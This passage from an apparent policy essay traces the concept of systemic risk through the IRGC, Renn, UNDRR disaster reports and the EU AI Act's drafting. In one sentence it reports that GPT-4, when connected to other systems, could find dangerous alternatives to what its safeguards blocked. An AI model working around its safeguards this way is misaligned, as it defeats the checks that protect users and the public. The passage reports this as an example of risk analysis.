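The International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a Swiss-based organisation that advises public bodies and companies on handling risk, took a more practical approach to the subject. Its general framework of 2005 deals with risks marked by complexity, uncertainty and ambiguity, according to IRGC's *Guidelines for the Governance of Systemic Risks* (2018). *Conceptualizing social risk in relation to climate change and assisted ecosystem adaptation* distinguishes these three. A problem is complex when it has many interacting causes and feedback loops, so that nobody can predict the outcome from one component. A problem is uncertain when there are large gaps in knowledge, or when systems respond differently to the same stimulus. A problem is ambiguous when people disagree about what the risk means.

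A shrinking fish stock can present all of these problems. Its size depends on water temperature, prey, predators and fishing fleets, which affect one another (complexity). Biologists may not know how many young fish survive, and two similar stocks may respond differently to the same quota (uncertainty). Two experts may read the same catch records as evidence of overfishing or of a natural cycle. Even if they agree on overfishing, they may disagree about how many jobs in fishing towns are worth giving up to restore the stock (ambiguity). More research will help biologists estimate how many young fish survive, but it cannot settle a disagreement about values, so the people affected need some part in the decision.

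The 2005 framework applied these categories to risks in general. Renn later applied them to systemic risks in work with the biologist Manfred Laubichler, the social scientist Pia-Johanna Schweizer and others. *Systemic Risks from Different Perspectives* (Renn, Laubichler and colleagues, 2022) describes such risks as highly complex, with multiple uncertainties, major ambiguities and effects that reach beyond the system of origin. It concludes that no single numerical estimate can capture a systemic risk, and recommends using several indicators and scenarios. Ambiguity is an important addition to the four properties listed in the 2017 paper, which recognised that people disagree about which futures are catastrophic but did not list this disagreement as a property.

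Effects that spread beyond the original system are often called ripple effects. The idea comes from research on the social amplification of risk, which Renn helped develop. *The social amplification of risk framework* defines ripples as the secondary and tertiary consequences of a hazard, which travel through human connections as people exchange information and form opinions. Mad cow disease did much of its economic damage this way, since German consumers gave up beef in response to news from Britain. A map of physical connections, such as pipes, cables and trade routes, would show only some of the paths a ripple can take.

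### Conventional and systemic risks in the 2018 guidelines

More than 40 experts contributed to the IRGC's guidelines, which offer organisations a seven-step procedure and expressly avoid building a theory. The guidelines attribute systemic risks to complex adaptive systems, in which many parts respond to their surroundings and to one another, so that the whole behaves in ways that nobody could work out from the parts alone. They distinguish three types of risk:

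| Type | Definition | Examples | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Known and well defined | Bicycle theft, salmonella, car accidents, obesity | Standard practices, such as regulation |
| Emerging | New, or known but appearing in new conditions | New products of synthetic biology, malaria at higher latitudes | Early detection and readiness to revise decisions |
| Systemic | Individual failures threaten a system through contagion | The 2008 crisis, the Aral Sea, pandemics, climate change | Adapting or transforming the organisation and the system |

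The types can overlap, because a systemic risk may first appear as an emerging one. The definition of systemic risk in the table comes from a 2015 article by the sociologist Miguel Centeno and colleagues. The IRGC also quotes Kaufman and Scott with approval, without mentioning the burning match, and adopts most of Renn's properties. It softens "global" to "potentially global", by which it means not confined within borders.

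One danger in complex adaptive systems is a regime shift, a move from one stable state to another. The guidelines illustrate it with a ball lying in one of two hollows. A strong push can send the ball over the ridge into the other hollow. The hollow may also become shallower over time, until a small push is enough. Investigators who look only at the last push will miss the slow change that allowed it to move the ball. Moving the ball back may take far more effort than dislodging it did.

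Losses from systemic risks also tend to be fat-tailed, so extreme losses are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose losses exceed €100 million in one year out of a hundred. With a fat tail, they might exceed €1 billion in one year out of a thousand and €10 billion in one out of ten thousand. With a bell curve, losses of €1 billion would practically never occur. Several decades of records could look much the same in either case, so an insurer who relied on them might hold far too little capital.

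The IRGC, drawing on Renn, gives several reasons why people tend to neglect such risks. They expect causes to be close to their effects in time and space. They also learn by trial and error, but in a system with a tipping point an error may have no bad consequences for years and then have them all at once. Anyone who pays to reduce the risk shares the benefit with those who pay nothing. Responsibility is also spread so widely that nobody has the authority to act on the system as a whole. The British Academy gave a similar explanation when Queen Elizabeth II asked why nobody had foreseen the 2008 crisis. Everyone had seemed to be doing their own job properly, and each individual risk may rightly have looked small, but "the risk to the system as a whole was vast".

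### The Aral Sea

The Aral Sea in Central Asia was once one of the world's four largest lakes. It began to shrink in the 1960s because irrigation projects for cotton and wheat had diverted the two main rivers that fed it. By 2007 it had shrunk to 10% of its original size, and by 2014 its eastern basin had dried up completely. The retreating water left a desert of salt, pesticide residues and toxic waste, which winds turned into poisonous dust storms that damaged public health across the region. According to the IRGC, the lake could not return to its original state even after the cause had gone, because it had crossed a threshold.

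This case shows both regime shifts and ripple effects. A decision about agriculture destroyed an ecosystem, and the damage then spread to public health. An assessment limited to crop yields would have missed most of the harm. The case fits the IRGC's definition less well, because that definition refers to individual failures spreading by contagion, and the irrigation canals worked as their builders intended while the lake visibly shrank for decades. It doesn't fit the 2017 list comfortably either, because the disaster was regional rather than global. The financial crisis fits both descriptions much better, unsurprisingly, since Renn and colleagues built their concept around it.

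### A criterion or a family of examples?

Renn and colleagues acknowledge that their concept rests on examples, and they see no need for a single standard definition. This is reasonable for research, since biologists have studied life productively without agreeing on where it begins. But Renn and colleagues rejected other definitions for failing to draw a clear line, so it is fair to ask whether theirs does.

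The word "global" does exclude the match and the single bankruptcy, but it also excludes the Aral Sea and a power failure that paralyses one country. Perhaps for this reason, Lucas and colleagues, with Renn among them, replaced "global" with "transboundary" a year later. They also returned to Kaufman and Scott's definition, taking the system to be one that provides a vital service such as energy or financial stability. This rules out the collapse of a car or a sewing machine. However, a system that provides a vital service is hard to distinguish from one on which society depends, so the questions Renn had put to the OECD apply here too: how vital must the service be, and to how many people?

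Complex dynamics alone do not make a risk systemic. Water passes a critical point when it freezes, and Renn and colleagues concede that many critical transitions have nothing to do with systemic risk. In their account, a transition poses a systemic risk when somebody regards a possible outcome as catastrophic, and people disagree about which outcomes are catastrophic. The concept can also be applied very broadly. The IRGC's guidelines, for example, count the changes in personal transport, including ride-hailing services such as Uber and self-driving cars, as a source of new systemic risks to taxi drivers, garages and car park operators. These changes spread through connected markets, but many economists would call the result ordinary competition.

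Renn's most recent review, *Polycrisis and Systemic Risk* (Liu and Renn, 2025), acknowledges "an inflation of definitions" and lists fourteen of them. It also cites a 2015 complaint by Mila Getmansky and colleagues that the literature lacked precision and clarity. Even so, it reports a consensus on four properties: complex networks with feedback loops, nonlinear effects with tipping points, causes that cross political and disciplinary boundaries, and deep uncertainty about causes and consequences. These are close to the properties listed in 2018. Several of the works cited are by Renn or his co-authors, which makes the consensus less impressive than it sounds. However, a recent research agenda, *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, suggests wider use of this approach. It also works from a list of traits, including delayed and nonlinear effects and impacts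 that cross jurisdictions.

The approach is clearly useful as a guide to what an assessor should examine. Renn and colleagues cite research on bank stress tests which found that a bank's position in the financial network matters at least as much as its size. A regulator who ranked banks by size alone would overlook a medium-sized bank that connects many others. An assessor using the four properties would look for such connections, and for slow changes such as rising private debt. The properties do not specify how much interconnection or debt is too much, and nothing in the theory suggests that one figure would suit every system.

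This is a serious weakness when an authority wants to use the concept to justify intervention. In 2009 the American economist John Taylor argued that systemic risk had no clear operational definition or measure. Christian Noyer, then governor of the French central bank, called it the risk that financial regulation had failed to capture. Renn and colleagues read the exchange as a dispute about power as well as definitions, because the two men disagreed about what regulators may legitimately do, for example when a large bank is in distress. A regulator with only a family of examples would have to argue that each new case was similar enough to 2008, and the bank's lawyers could always point to a difference.

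## United Nations disaster-risk reports: risks built up by vulnerability

Critics of Renn's approach objected that explanations based on feedback and thresholds can obscure who made the decisions. Disaster researchers start with those decisions. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), which publishes a Global Assessment Report every three years, holds that disasters are not natural events, even when a storm or earthquake triggers them. UNDRR's *Our World at Risk* (2022) traces them to patterns of development, inequality and political choices that form over many years.

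### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

In UNDRR's account, disaster risk depends on the combination of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. A hazard is a process, event or human activity that may cause harm, such as a flood, an epidemic or a chemical accident. Exposure is the presence of people, homes and other assets in places the hazard can reach. Vulnerability covers the physical, social, economic and environmental conditions that make those people and assets more susceptible to harm. Exposure and vulnerability call for different remedies, though the OECD had included exposure in vulnerability in 2003. A town can reduce its exposure by keeping houses off a flood plain, and its vulnerability by building stronger houses.

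Suppose a river has a 1% chance of a severe flood each year. If 1,000 houses stand on its flood plain and a flood would destroy 10% of them, the average loss is one house a year. The town then approves 2,000 cheap houses on the same land, and a flood would now destroy 30% of the total, or 900 houses. The average loss rises to nine houses a year, although the river has not changed. The added risk came from ordinary decisions and existed from the day people moved in.

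UNDRR's *Global Assessment Report on Disaster Risk Reduction* (2019) describes a real case of this kind in Lagos, Nigeria. Between 1986 and 2002, developed land grew by 13%, while the area covered by mangroves, swamp thickets and other vegetation that could absorb coastal floods shrank by 11%. Poor residents settled on sand infill, which was cheap because it could not support solid buildings. Floods later struck several of these settlements.

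Comparisons between countries also suggest that vulnerability matters a great deal. Since 1990, 92% of the deaths in internationally reported natural-hazard disasters have occurred in low- and middle-income countries, though more than four-fifths of the world's people live there. A better comparison is UNDRR's estimate that people in the least developed countries are on average six times more likely than those in rich countries to be injured, lose or have to leave their home, or need emergency help in a disaster. This estimate still does not isolate vulnerability, because some poor countries also face more frequent storms and floods.

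Small disasters cause much of the total damage. UNDRR uses "intensive risk" for the risk from rare, severe events such as major earthquakes, and "extensive risk" for the risk from frequent, local events such as seasonal floods. It attributes 68.5% of economic losses between 2005 and 2017 to extensive risk, and adds that poor households often absorb these losses without any record of them.

### Three accounts of systemic risk

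The 2019 report formally defines a systemic risk as one that lies inside a system that people do not regard as a risk and therefore don't usually track or manage. The system still has a "latent or cumulative risk potential" to harm its own overall performance when some of its characteristics change. An electricity grid that works every day while its owner postpones maintenance fits this definition well. Climate change fits less easily because governments have tracked it for decades, but UNDRR also treats it as a systemic risk.

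Hochrainer-Stigler and Linnerooth-Bayer (2019), in *Systemic risk governance*, a later section of the same report, use a stricter definition: a systemic risk, once it materialises, "by definition" brings down the entire system or at least seriously impairs it. They also argue that adding up separate estimates for the parts cannot measure such a risk. They give the example of the financial crisis. Analysts had put the probability of a crisis in the United States in 2007 at between 0.6% and 1%. One crisis cannot prove an estimate of 1% wrong, but Hochrainer-Stigler and Linnerooth-Bayer point out that the early-warning systems also missed signals that now look clear.

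A third account comes from the 2022 *Briefing Note on Systemic Risk*, which Jana Sillmann and colleagues wrote for the International Science Council, UNDRR and Risk KAN, a research network on emergent risks and extreme events. They reviewed definitions from many disciplines and found that usage still varied. As UNDRR summarises their view, a risk is systemic because the outcome of a policy, an action or a hazard can depend on how the elements of the affected systems interact, which may make the overall effect worse or milder. Under this definition, a systemic risk does not have to involve a hidden danger or a breakdown.

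UNDRR based its 2022 account on the briefing note. It kept the 2019 wording about risks embedded in systems that nobody tracks, but wrote that systemic risk "can be" of this kind, which removes the difficulty with climate change. It also said that systemic risk need not lead to complete failure and can occur at any scale, from local to global. In 2017, Renn and colleagues had required systemic risks to be global, so a regional disaster such as the loss of the Aral Sea fits UNDRR's account more easily than theirs.

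The three texts therefore differ over whether a systemic risk must be one that people overlook and how much damage it must be able to do. They agree that systemic risk comes from within systems and depends on connections, but they are not independent of one another. Stefan Hochrainer-Stigler worked on both the 2019 section and the briefing note, UNDRR co-published the note, and its 2022 list of the attributes of systemic risk draws partly on Renn's work.

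In food supply, trade can either limit or spread the harm from failed harvests. If drought ruins the harvest in one major grain region, importers can usually limit the damage by buying elsewhere. UNDRR warns that if several regions fail in the same year, the system may cross a threshold beyond which each further failure does disproportionate harm. The same trade links then spread shortages and high prices to all importers.

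The chance of simultaneous failures is easy to underestimate. UNDRR cites research showing that disasters such as floods are often more closely correlated across regions when they are extreme. Suppose two river basins each have a 1% chance of an extreme flood in a given year. If the floods are independent, both basins flood in one year out of 10,000. If an extreme flood in one basin means a 50% chance of one in the other, both flood in one year out of 200. An insurer who knew the risk for each basin exactly but assumed the floods were independent would underestimate the chance of both flooding by a factor of 50.

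### Hurricane Maria in Dominica and Puerto Rico

UNDRR's best-documented case is Hurricane Maria, which struck the Caribbean in September 2017. In Dominica, an island of about 75,000 people, it killed at least 65 and affected 93% of the population. Damage and losses came to $1.3 billion, or 225% of the previous year's gross domestic product. Figures from Dominica's government show how many sectors the storm reached:

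| Sector | Damage in Dominica |
|---|---|
| Housing | 62% of houses heavily damaged |
| Electricity | 90% of people without power for more than four months |
| Water | 43 of 44 systems out of operation |
| Health | All 53 facilities damaged |
| Emergency services | 5 of 11 police stations and 4 of 8 fire and ambulance stations severely damaged |
| Farming | More than 90% of crops destroyed; 45% of cattle and 90% of chickens lost |
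| Food | 24,000 people severely or borderline food insecure |

These figures show an enormous disaster but are weaker evidence of a cascade. The same wind and rain hit houses, clinics and farms directly, so most of the damage could have occurred even if the sectors had been unconnected. The clearest sign of harm spreading between sectors is in the last row, since people went short of food partly because the storm had destroyed crops and livestock.

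In Puerto Rico, the harm spread from one sector to another. The hurricane caused what UNDRR calls the largest blackout in US history. A major medical supplier in San Juan could not maintain production, and other manufacturers could not make drugs for diabetes, cancer and heart conditions. UNDRR reports that hospitals around the world then faced a critical shortage of intravenous bags, whose price rose by 600%. UNDRR does not give the starting price or say how long the increase lasted, so the figure is better evidence that the shock reached distant hospitals than of its total cost.

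An official in charge of Puerto Rico's economic development called the lack of electricity "the root of everything". UNDRR attributes the length and extent of the damage largely to decades of underinvestment in the grid. Those who postponed that spending helped create the risk long before the storm formed.

An analyst who studied only the hazard would have estimated the hurricane's path, wind speed and rainfall. Even with all three exactly right, the analyst could have missed that the grid was in poor condition and that drug factories could not operate without it. Studying exposure and vulnerability on the island would have corrected much of this. But a map of the people and buildings at risk would not have included a hospital thousands of kilometres away, because it was never exposed to the wind. To find it, the analyst would also have had to trace where the factories' products went.

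The case fits UNDRR's 2022 account better than the stricter 2019 statement. Puerto Rico's electricity system broke down, but the worldwide supply of medicines did not. Less medicine was available, at a much higher price, and patients could still suffer as a result.

### Better data and joint planning

According to *Risk*, another chapter of UNDRR's 2019 report, research on hazards still dominates the study of risk, and methods for measuring vulnerability are much less developed. UNDRR therefore advises governments to start by collecting data broken down by age, gender, income, disability and location, and by examining losses household by household.

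Averages can hide the worst effects of a disaster. In a district where 900 households earn €20,000 a year and 100 earn €4,000, a flood might cost each richer household €200 and each poorer one €2,000. The poorer households would lose half their income, while the district's total loss, about 2% of its income, would look manageable. Something similar happened in Pakistan, where the 2010 floods pushed an estimated 35.6% of the people affected below the poverty line.

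In 2022 UNDRR added that governments and companies often measure the wrong things. Private risk assessments usually cover only 12 months, and public cost–benefit analysis often leaves out health, clean air and the state of ecosystems. UNDRR also recommends presenting risks in ways that suit how people judge them. People are more likely to protect their property when told it has more than a one-in-five chance of a severe flood or fire in 25 years than when told the chance is one in 100 each year. These describe the same risk, since a one-in-100 annual chance gives a 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22%, chance of at least one such event in 25 years.

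The second large demand is for ministries to plan together. UNDRR wants national planning bodies with members from every sector, because a finance ministry that cuts spending on the grid may create a problem for the health ministry. UNDRR's *Systemic risks, the Sendai Framework and the 2030 Agenda* illustrates the point with the 2011 floods around Bangkok, which halted many small suppliers and left factories as far away as Japan short of parts. Some of the suppliers kept sensitive equipment at ground level, and few had contingency plans or suitable insurance.

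The floods prompted new work in the Philippines, where micro, small and medium-sized firms make up 99.56% of businesses and provide almost 63% of jobs. Separate agencies handled small business, finance, disasters and climate adaptation, but had no clear way to work together on these firms' resilience. In 2016 a joint group brought together business associations and several government bodies, including the trade department and the civil defence office. A partnership between government and business has since trained about 7,000 owners to keep their firms running after a disaster. This is a practical response to divided responsibility, but the number of owners trained does not show how much damage the next flood will do.

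Governments endorsed much of this programme in the Sendai Framework, an agreement on reducing disaster risk that UN members adopted in 2015. But the agreement is voluntary, unlike the resilience duties in EU law. Funding has also been scarce. Between 2005 and 2017, aid for reducing disaster risk came to $5.2 billion, or 3.8% of humanitarian financing, and most of the rest went to responding after disasters.

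It is harder to decide who should answer for losses that many parties helped cause. Hochrainer-Stigler and Linnerooth-Bayer propose a principle of collective responsibility, but admit that identifying the responsible parties and assigning liability is almost impossible. In the Puerto Rican case, the grid's managers, the governments that funded it, the drug companies and the hospitals that relied on a few suppliers all contributed to the losses, and no simple rule divides responsibility among them.

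These reports discuss artificial intelligence only briefly, mostly as a tool for analysing risk. In 2019 UNDRR also listed farms' heavy reliance on smart technology that uses AI, such as robotic milking machines, as a feature that could make food systems more vulnerable to cyberattack. The danger in this example comes from the network of farms, processors and transport firms that depend on the technology. In 2022 UNDRR advised people using AI in disaster work to consider human rights and the biases that developers may build into their algorithms.

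### Does the concept cover everything?

Systemic risk may seem to cover almost any large problem, since it includes hurricanes, pandemics, bank failures and cyberattacks. Some later definitions are even wider. *Facing Global Risks* (2024), from the Accelerator for Systemic Risk Assessment (ASRA), an international research and policy network, defines systemic risk as the potential for multiple, increasingly severe and interconnected impacts on "coupled natural and human systems". A long war, a famine or a deep recession would qualify, and calling every serious problem systemic doesn't help a government decide which to tackle first. Palumbo (2026), in *Charting systemic risk management as a regulatory paradigm in EU digital legislation*, notes that there is no unified theory of systemic risk for society as a whole.

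UNDRR has conceded part of this, saying in 2019 that its definitions might overlap and in 2022 that a common language of risk remained elusive. But the briefing note's emphasis on interaction excludes some large problems. Radon gas in homes causes many cancers, but the total is essentially the sum of what happens in each house. By contrast, the shortage of intravenous bags reached hospitals outside the hurricane's path only because they depended on Puerto Rican factories.

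This suggests estimating the harm with and without the connections and comparing the two. For radon, the estimates would be almost the same. Like Renn's four properties, the comparison sets no threshold, and for most systems nobody has the data to calculate the difference precisely. A rough answer may be enough for a planning ministry to decide which supplier or power line to examine first.

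## The case for the AI Act's narrower legal category

Much of the case for the Act's narrow use of "systemic risk" rests on the need for a rule that lets a company work out in advance whether it must comply, because the authority enforcing it can fine the company 3% of its worldwide turnover. A planning ministry, by contrast, can act on a rough estimate of which connections matter most. The drafting history partly supports this argument, since the negotiators had largely decided which models to regulate before they named the category.

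### From "high risk" to "systemic risk"

The Commission's April 2021 proposal sorted AI by its use, and the Commission expected no more than 5% to 15% of applications to count as high-risk. Companies that supplied a trained model to someone else only had to cooperate with their customers. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) explains that the Commission was thinking mostly of narrow models, such as image classifiers.

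Models with many uses did not fit this scheme. In the Council of the European Union, where national governments negotiate, Slovenia's presidency left general-purpose AI out of the draft in 2021, and France's presidency gave it a separate title in 2022. On 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the governments agreed to extend some of the duties for high-risk systems to general-purpose AI, though a provider could avoid them by ruling out high-risk uses in its terms. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (2024) that the popularity of such systems surprised EU legislators.

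The European Parliament was working more slowly and had time to react. In June 2023 it voted for duties on all providers of "foundation models", then a common name for large models that others can adapt to many purposes. Providers would have had to identify and reduce the harm their models might do to people's health, safety and rights, the environment and democracy. A month later the Brussels think tank Bruegel, in *Adapting the European Union AI Act to deal with generative artificial intelligence* (2023), suggested reserving the full set of duties for "systemically important" foundation models.

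Spain, which held the Council presidency that autumn, took up the idea of tiers in a note to the other governments dated 17 October (Council of the European Union, *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2023). It proposed extra duties for "very capable foundation models" and, separately, for general-purpose systems with very many users. The presidency mentioned systemic risk as a possible result, such as a "risk to life or public health at large", but did not use the term to name either group.

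France and Germany objected that the law should be based on the risk of AI systems, not models, according to Agence Europe's *AI Act, co-legislators attempt to reach agreement on foundation models*. On 18 November, they and Italy circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead of binding rules, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in *AI Act at risk* (2023), attributes their resistance to pressure from domestic AI companies. It says the Commission responded with a compromise that kept the tiers but weakened the rules overall.

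On 28 November, ten days after the joint paper, the Spanish presidency circulated another note under the same title, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). The presidency replaced "foundation model" with "general-purpose AI model", a term it considered more technology-neutral, and now called the upper tier "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk".

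| | 17 October 2023 | 28 November 2023 | Final Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper tier | Very capable foundation models; general-purpose systems used at scale | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk | General-purpose AI models with systemic risk |
| Training computation | Level expected of the best models of 2024–25 | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Reach | 10,000 business users or 45 million end-users, as a separate tier | 10,000 business users, sufficient alone | One of seven criteria for designation |
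| Harm described | To life, public health and democratic processes | To products, capital, services and society, including national security, public policy and public health | To public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |

The October note already contained the main rules for this tier. A model that passed a compute threshold would be presumed to belong to it, the provider could contest that presumption, and a new AI Office could add models below the threshold. The negotiators then renamed the tier and wrote a definition of systemic risk to go with it, which helps explain why the definition refers to the capabilities of the most advanced models.

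The details kept changing until the end. The compute threshold fell tenfold in the days before the political agreement of 8 December. According to Kutterer, the definition in that agreement required both a significant market impact through reach and negative effects on health, safety or the other interests. The final text has "or" instead of "and", so either is enough.

### Where the drafters found the term

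There is no visible sign that the Act's drafters used the risk-governance literature. Neither Council note refers to the OECD's 2003 report, the IRGC, Renn or the UN's disaster-risk work in its proposals on these models, and Kutterer's account of the drafting doesn't mention them either. Bruegel cited the OECD, but for its work on language models and AI incidents. Carey's comparison of the Act with the OECD's and Renn's concepts is Carey's own analysis and isn't evidence of what the drafters read. Some drafters may still have known this literature, and part of the preparatory work, including the Commission's guidance to the negotiators, was not public when Kutterer wrote.

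The borrowings from other EU laws are much easier to see. The October figure of 45 million end-users matches the threshold for very large platforms in the Digital Services Act, and Kutterer traces the provider's right to contest its classification to the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large technology companies. Financial law is another likely source. The November draft describes a risk "with the potential to cause serious negative impact" on services, capital and products. The EU's 2010 financial definition, as quoted by Hacker and colleagues, has "with the potential to have serious negative consequences for the internal market". The wording is similar, but the note does not cite a source.

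Kutterer thinks time pressure, the debate over existential risk and the similarity to the risks of online platforms probably all shaped the result. She does not see the new category as a break with the Act's risk-based approach. In her view, a systemic risk is by nature not tied to one use, so a law that sorted products only by use needed another category for it.

### An addressee, a trigger and a supervisor

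Systemic risk in the scholarly sense is often no one's clear responsibility, as with the shortage of medical supplies after Hurricane Maria. The Act avoids this problem by putting the duty on the model's provider. During the negotiations, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, defended this choice in *Protect the EU AI Act*. It described foundation models as a "single failure point" and argued that the firms building on them know too little about how the models work to trace or correct a flaw. Bruegel gives the example of language bias in GPT-4. OpenAI knew that the model's training data favoured English, because more than 60% of websites are in English.

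Suppose 1,000 firms build products on one model, and testing it for a particular flaw costs €20,000. If every firm runs the test, they spend €20 million in total, and probably none can retrain the model. The provider can run the test once and correct the flaw for everyone, though the firms would still have to look for problems that arise from their own use of the model. Kutterer similarly observes that the rules target few companies but benefit everyone who builds on their models.

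A duty also needs a trigger that both sides can recognise. The Spanish presidency would have preferred to measure capabilities directly but conceded that "there are not yet tools and methodologies" for doing so, and proposed using computation until better methods existed. Bargaining had a large influence on the exact number, since Kutterer reports that the negotiators considered figures from 10^21 to 10^26, the highest 100,000 times the lowest. CERRE's *AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from another Brussels think tank, criticises the thresholds as "unidimensional". But a somewhat arbitrary number can make a workable rule. A speed limit of 50 km/h does not mark a natural boundary between safe and dangerous driving, yet drivers know when they have exceeded it. Nobody could say with the same confidence when a market has become interconnected enough to have a tipping point.

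The third requirement is a competent supervisor. The presidency argued that the complexity of these models made "centralising expertise" important, so it proposed an AI Office within the Commission and left ordinary AI systems to national authorities. Bruegel had warned that experts in the field were scarce. A single office can examine a few dozen models in some depth, but could hardly do so for every organisation whose dependence on AI might help a failure spread.

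Another argument, reconstructed here because neither Council note spells it out, is that a provider can test its model but not the economy. It can hire people to find out whether the model will help an attacker break into a hospital's network, but it has no practical way to learn how many hospitals share a backup supplier or how long each could treat patients without its records. If the law required the provider to estimate these things, it would have to guess, and a court might hesitate to punish it for guessing wrong.

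This is a good reason to limit what providers must do, but it doesn't show that the danger lies only in the model. If providers cannot trace the connections between organisations, somebody else has to. The presidency seems to have recognised this in October, when it wanted the AI Office to monitor trends and potential risks as well as enforce the rules.

### Do these risks grow with capability?

The legislators singled out advanced models because, according to Recital 110, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach. The recital also lists other influences, including a model's autonomy, its access to tools, how its provider releases it and whether users can remove its safeguards. The link with capability is plausible for several of the recital's examples. A model that can write only simple programs is of little use to a criminal who wants to attack a power company, but one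 that can find a weakness, write the attack and carry it out with other software could help someone who lacks those skills.

Early evidence on whether risk rises with capability was mixed. Kutterer says this link is commonly understood, but that how to measure it is much less clear. She examined the risks OpenAI listed when it released GPT-4 in 2023, which included bias, disinformation, weapons and cyberattacks. Developers had already identified most of them in smaller models. The main new risk came from connecting GPT-4 to other systems, which allowed it to find dangerous alternatives to things its safeguards blocked. This suggests that greater capability can add new risks, but that many of the older ones do not depend on a model being at the frontier.

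Industry made the second point during the negotiations. Google (2023) told legislators that the size or popularity of a model "does not predict its level of risk". The industry-backed Disruptive Competition Project's *AI Act* argued that a less capable model could do at least as much harm as a larger one. Companies with large models had an obvious interest in avoiding a special tier, and neither statement proves that capability is irrelevant. The statements are stronger as objections to using computation as a measure. Kutterer notes that small models trained on better data could already outperform larger ones, so the threshold can miss a capable model even if Recital 110 is right.

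The drafters also put advanced models in the category because of uncertainty about their outputs, which the November draft said "may not be known and understood" when the provider releases them. Carey objects that systemic risk then becomes a stand-in for uncertainty, which gives an appearance of control without settling whether the risks exist or how large they are. This is fair, but a legislator may have good reason to act before those questions are settled. If the Commission keeps the thresholds up to date, the Act's rules can start strict and loosen later, as those for genetic engineering did in the 1970s.

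### Sparing smaller firms

Concern for smaller companies appears throughout the negotiations. The Spanish presidency wanted to avoid a "disproportionate burden, especially on smaller actors", and Gulf News reported in October 2023 that negotiators hoped to constrain the largest models without overburdening startups. RCG's *AI Act Trilogue*, a position paper from a research group on global catastrophic risks, argued that strict rules for a narrow group of models would ease worries about the duties on all other models.

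Bruegel gave two reasons for such a division. Companies with systemically important models tend to be larger and can better afford to comply, and a mistake by a small firm with few customers tends to do less damage. A compute threshold identifies large companies fairly well, because training at that scale is expensive. It is a weaker guide to potential damage, which in Bruegel's argument depends on the number of customers. The November draft addressed this with its separate threshold of 10,000 business users, but under the final Act, reaching that number is no longer enough by itself to place a model in the category. A model that is cheap to train may therefore escape the strict duties even if it has a million users, unless the Commission designates it.

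The Disruptive Competition Project predicted that special rules for the largest models would encourage European companies to build less capable ones or leave. It offered no evidence, but a company close to the threshold would have a reason to stay below it.

### How financial law divides the task

EU financial law must also specify who has duties and what triggers them, but it does so without narrowing the definition of the risk. The 2010 regulation defines systemic risk as a disruption of the financial system, whichever institutions cause it. A separate law, the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013, requires authorities to identify systemically important banks. The authorities assess global banks by size, interconnectedness, complexity, cross-border activity and how easily others could replace their services. The banks they select must hold extra capital.

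A bank that is not on the list can still contribute to a systemic crisis. Suppose 1,000 small savings banks have all lent heavily against houses in the same region. None may be important enough to designate, but a fall in house prices could ruin them all at once. The 2010 definition covers that danger. A definition limited to risks "specific to" the largest banks would exclude it, along with many of the local bank failures of the 1930s.

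Bank supervisors have balance sheets, records of lending between banks and several well-studied crises to work from. Hacker and colleagues themselves observe that financial markets have relatively well-defined limits, while AI systems are more opaque. The drafters of the AI Act could not have copied the method supervisors use to score banks in 2023, because nobody had comparable data on who depended on which model. But they could still have separated a broad definition of the risk from a narrower list of regulated companies, as banking regulation does.

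### Separating the risk from the duty

Hacker and colleagues recommend this division. They accept that legislators may limit the strict duties in Article 55 to models above a certain level of computation or capability, models released after a certain date, or companies of a certain size. Such limits can protect small businesses, give companies a clear rule and direct enforcement to the most likely sources of harm. But they write that these policy reasons "should not be confused with the underlying risk assessment". Exempting a small firm from the duties does not imply that its model cannot cause a systemic risk.

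They also give examples of serious harm from older or less advanced models. Image generators well behind the frontier have produced sexualised pictures of real people, and ageing AI systems in banks have failed repeatedly. Under the Act's wording, these harms do not count as systemic risk if advanced models do not make them significantly worse. An older model can also drop out of the definition when better ones appear, even if thousands of firms still depend on it.

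The present definitions also make the Act harder to administer. Article 51 classifies a model as having systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, which the Act defines by comparison with the most advanced models. The Act then defines systemic risk as a risk specific to those capabilities. Kutterer calls this structure tautological and expects it to encourage providers to contest their classification. The International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act* also calls the definition "somewhat tautological". Hacker and colleagues try to avoid this circularity by reading Article 51 as requiring an actual systemic risk as well as advanced capabilities. Otherwise, they argue, the category would include a model whose near-perfect safeguards made it harmless.

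An amended Act could define systemic risk as a risk of significant harm that can spread at scale, and separately limit the duties to models trained with more than 10^25 operations. The companies covered, the supervisor and the threshold would stay the same. But the Commission could acknowledge that a model below the threshold poses a systemic risk and explain why another law, or no law, should deal with it.

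Hacker and colleagues do not address how this proposal would affect providers' workload. Article 55 requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks, so a broader definition could oblige them to study forms of discrimination that weaker models cause just as often. Defenders of the Act could reasonably say that its narrow definition keeps the duty focused on the risks that the provider's own technology adds. But legislators could achieve this in Article 55 itself, by asking each provider to assess only the systemic risks that its model causes or substantially increases.

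## Whether a systemic risk can belong to a single model

A provider can assess the systemic risks its model causes only if those risks can be traced to a single model. Article 3(65) of the AI Act implies that they can, because it ties systemic risk to a model's capabilities. Most risk scholars, however, place systemic risk in the relations between the parts of a system. Hacker and colleagues write that a definition based only on the advanced capabilities of single models "contradicts decades of research" in fields such as finance. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) examines behaviour that emerges when AI systems interact and that nobody could deduce by studying each system alone. If some systemic risks arise this way, testing a single model will not find them.

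### Ten banks and one model

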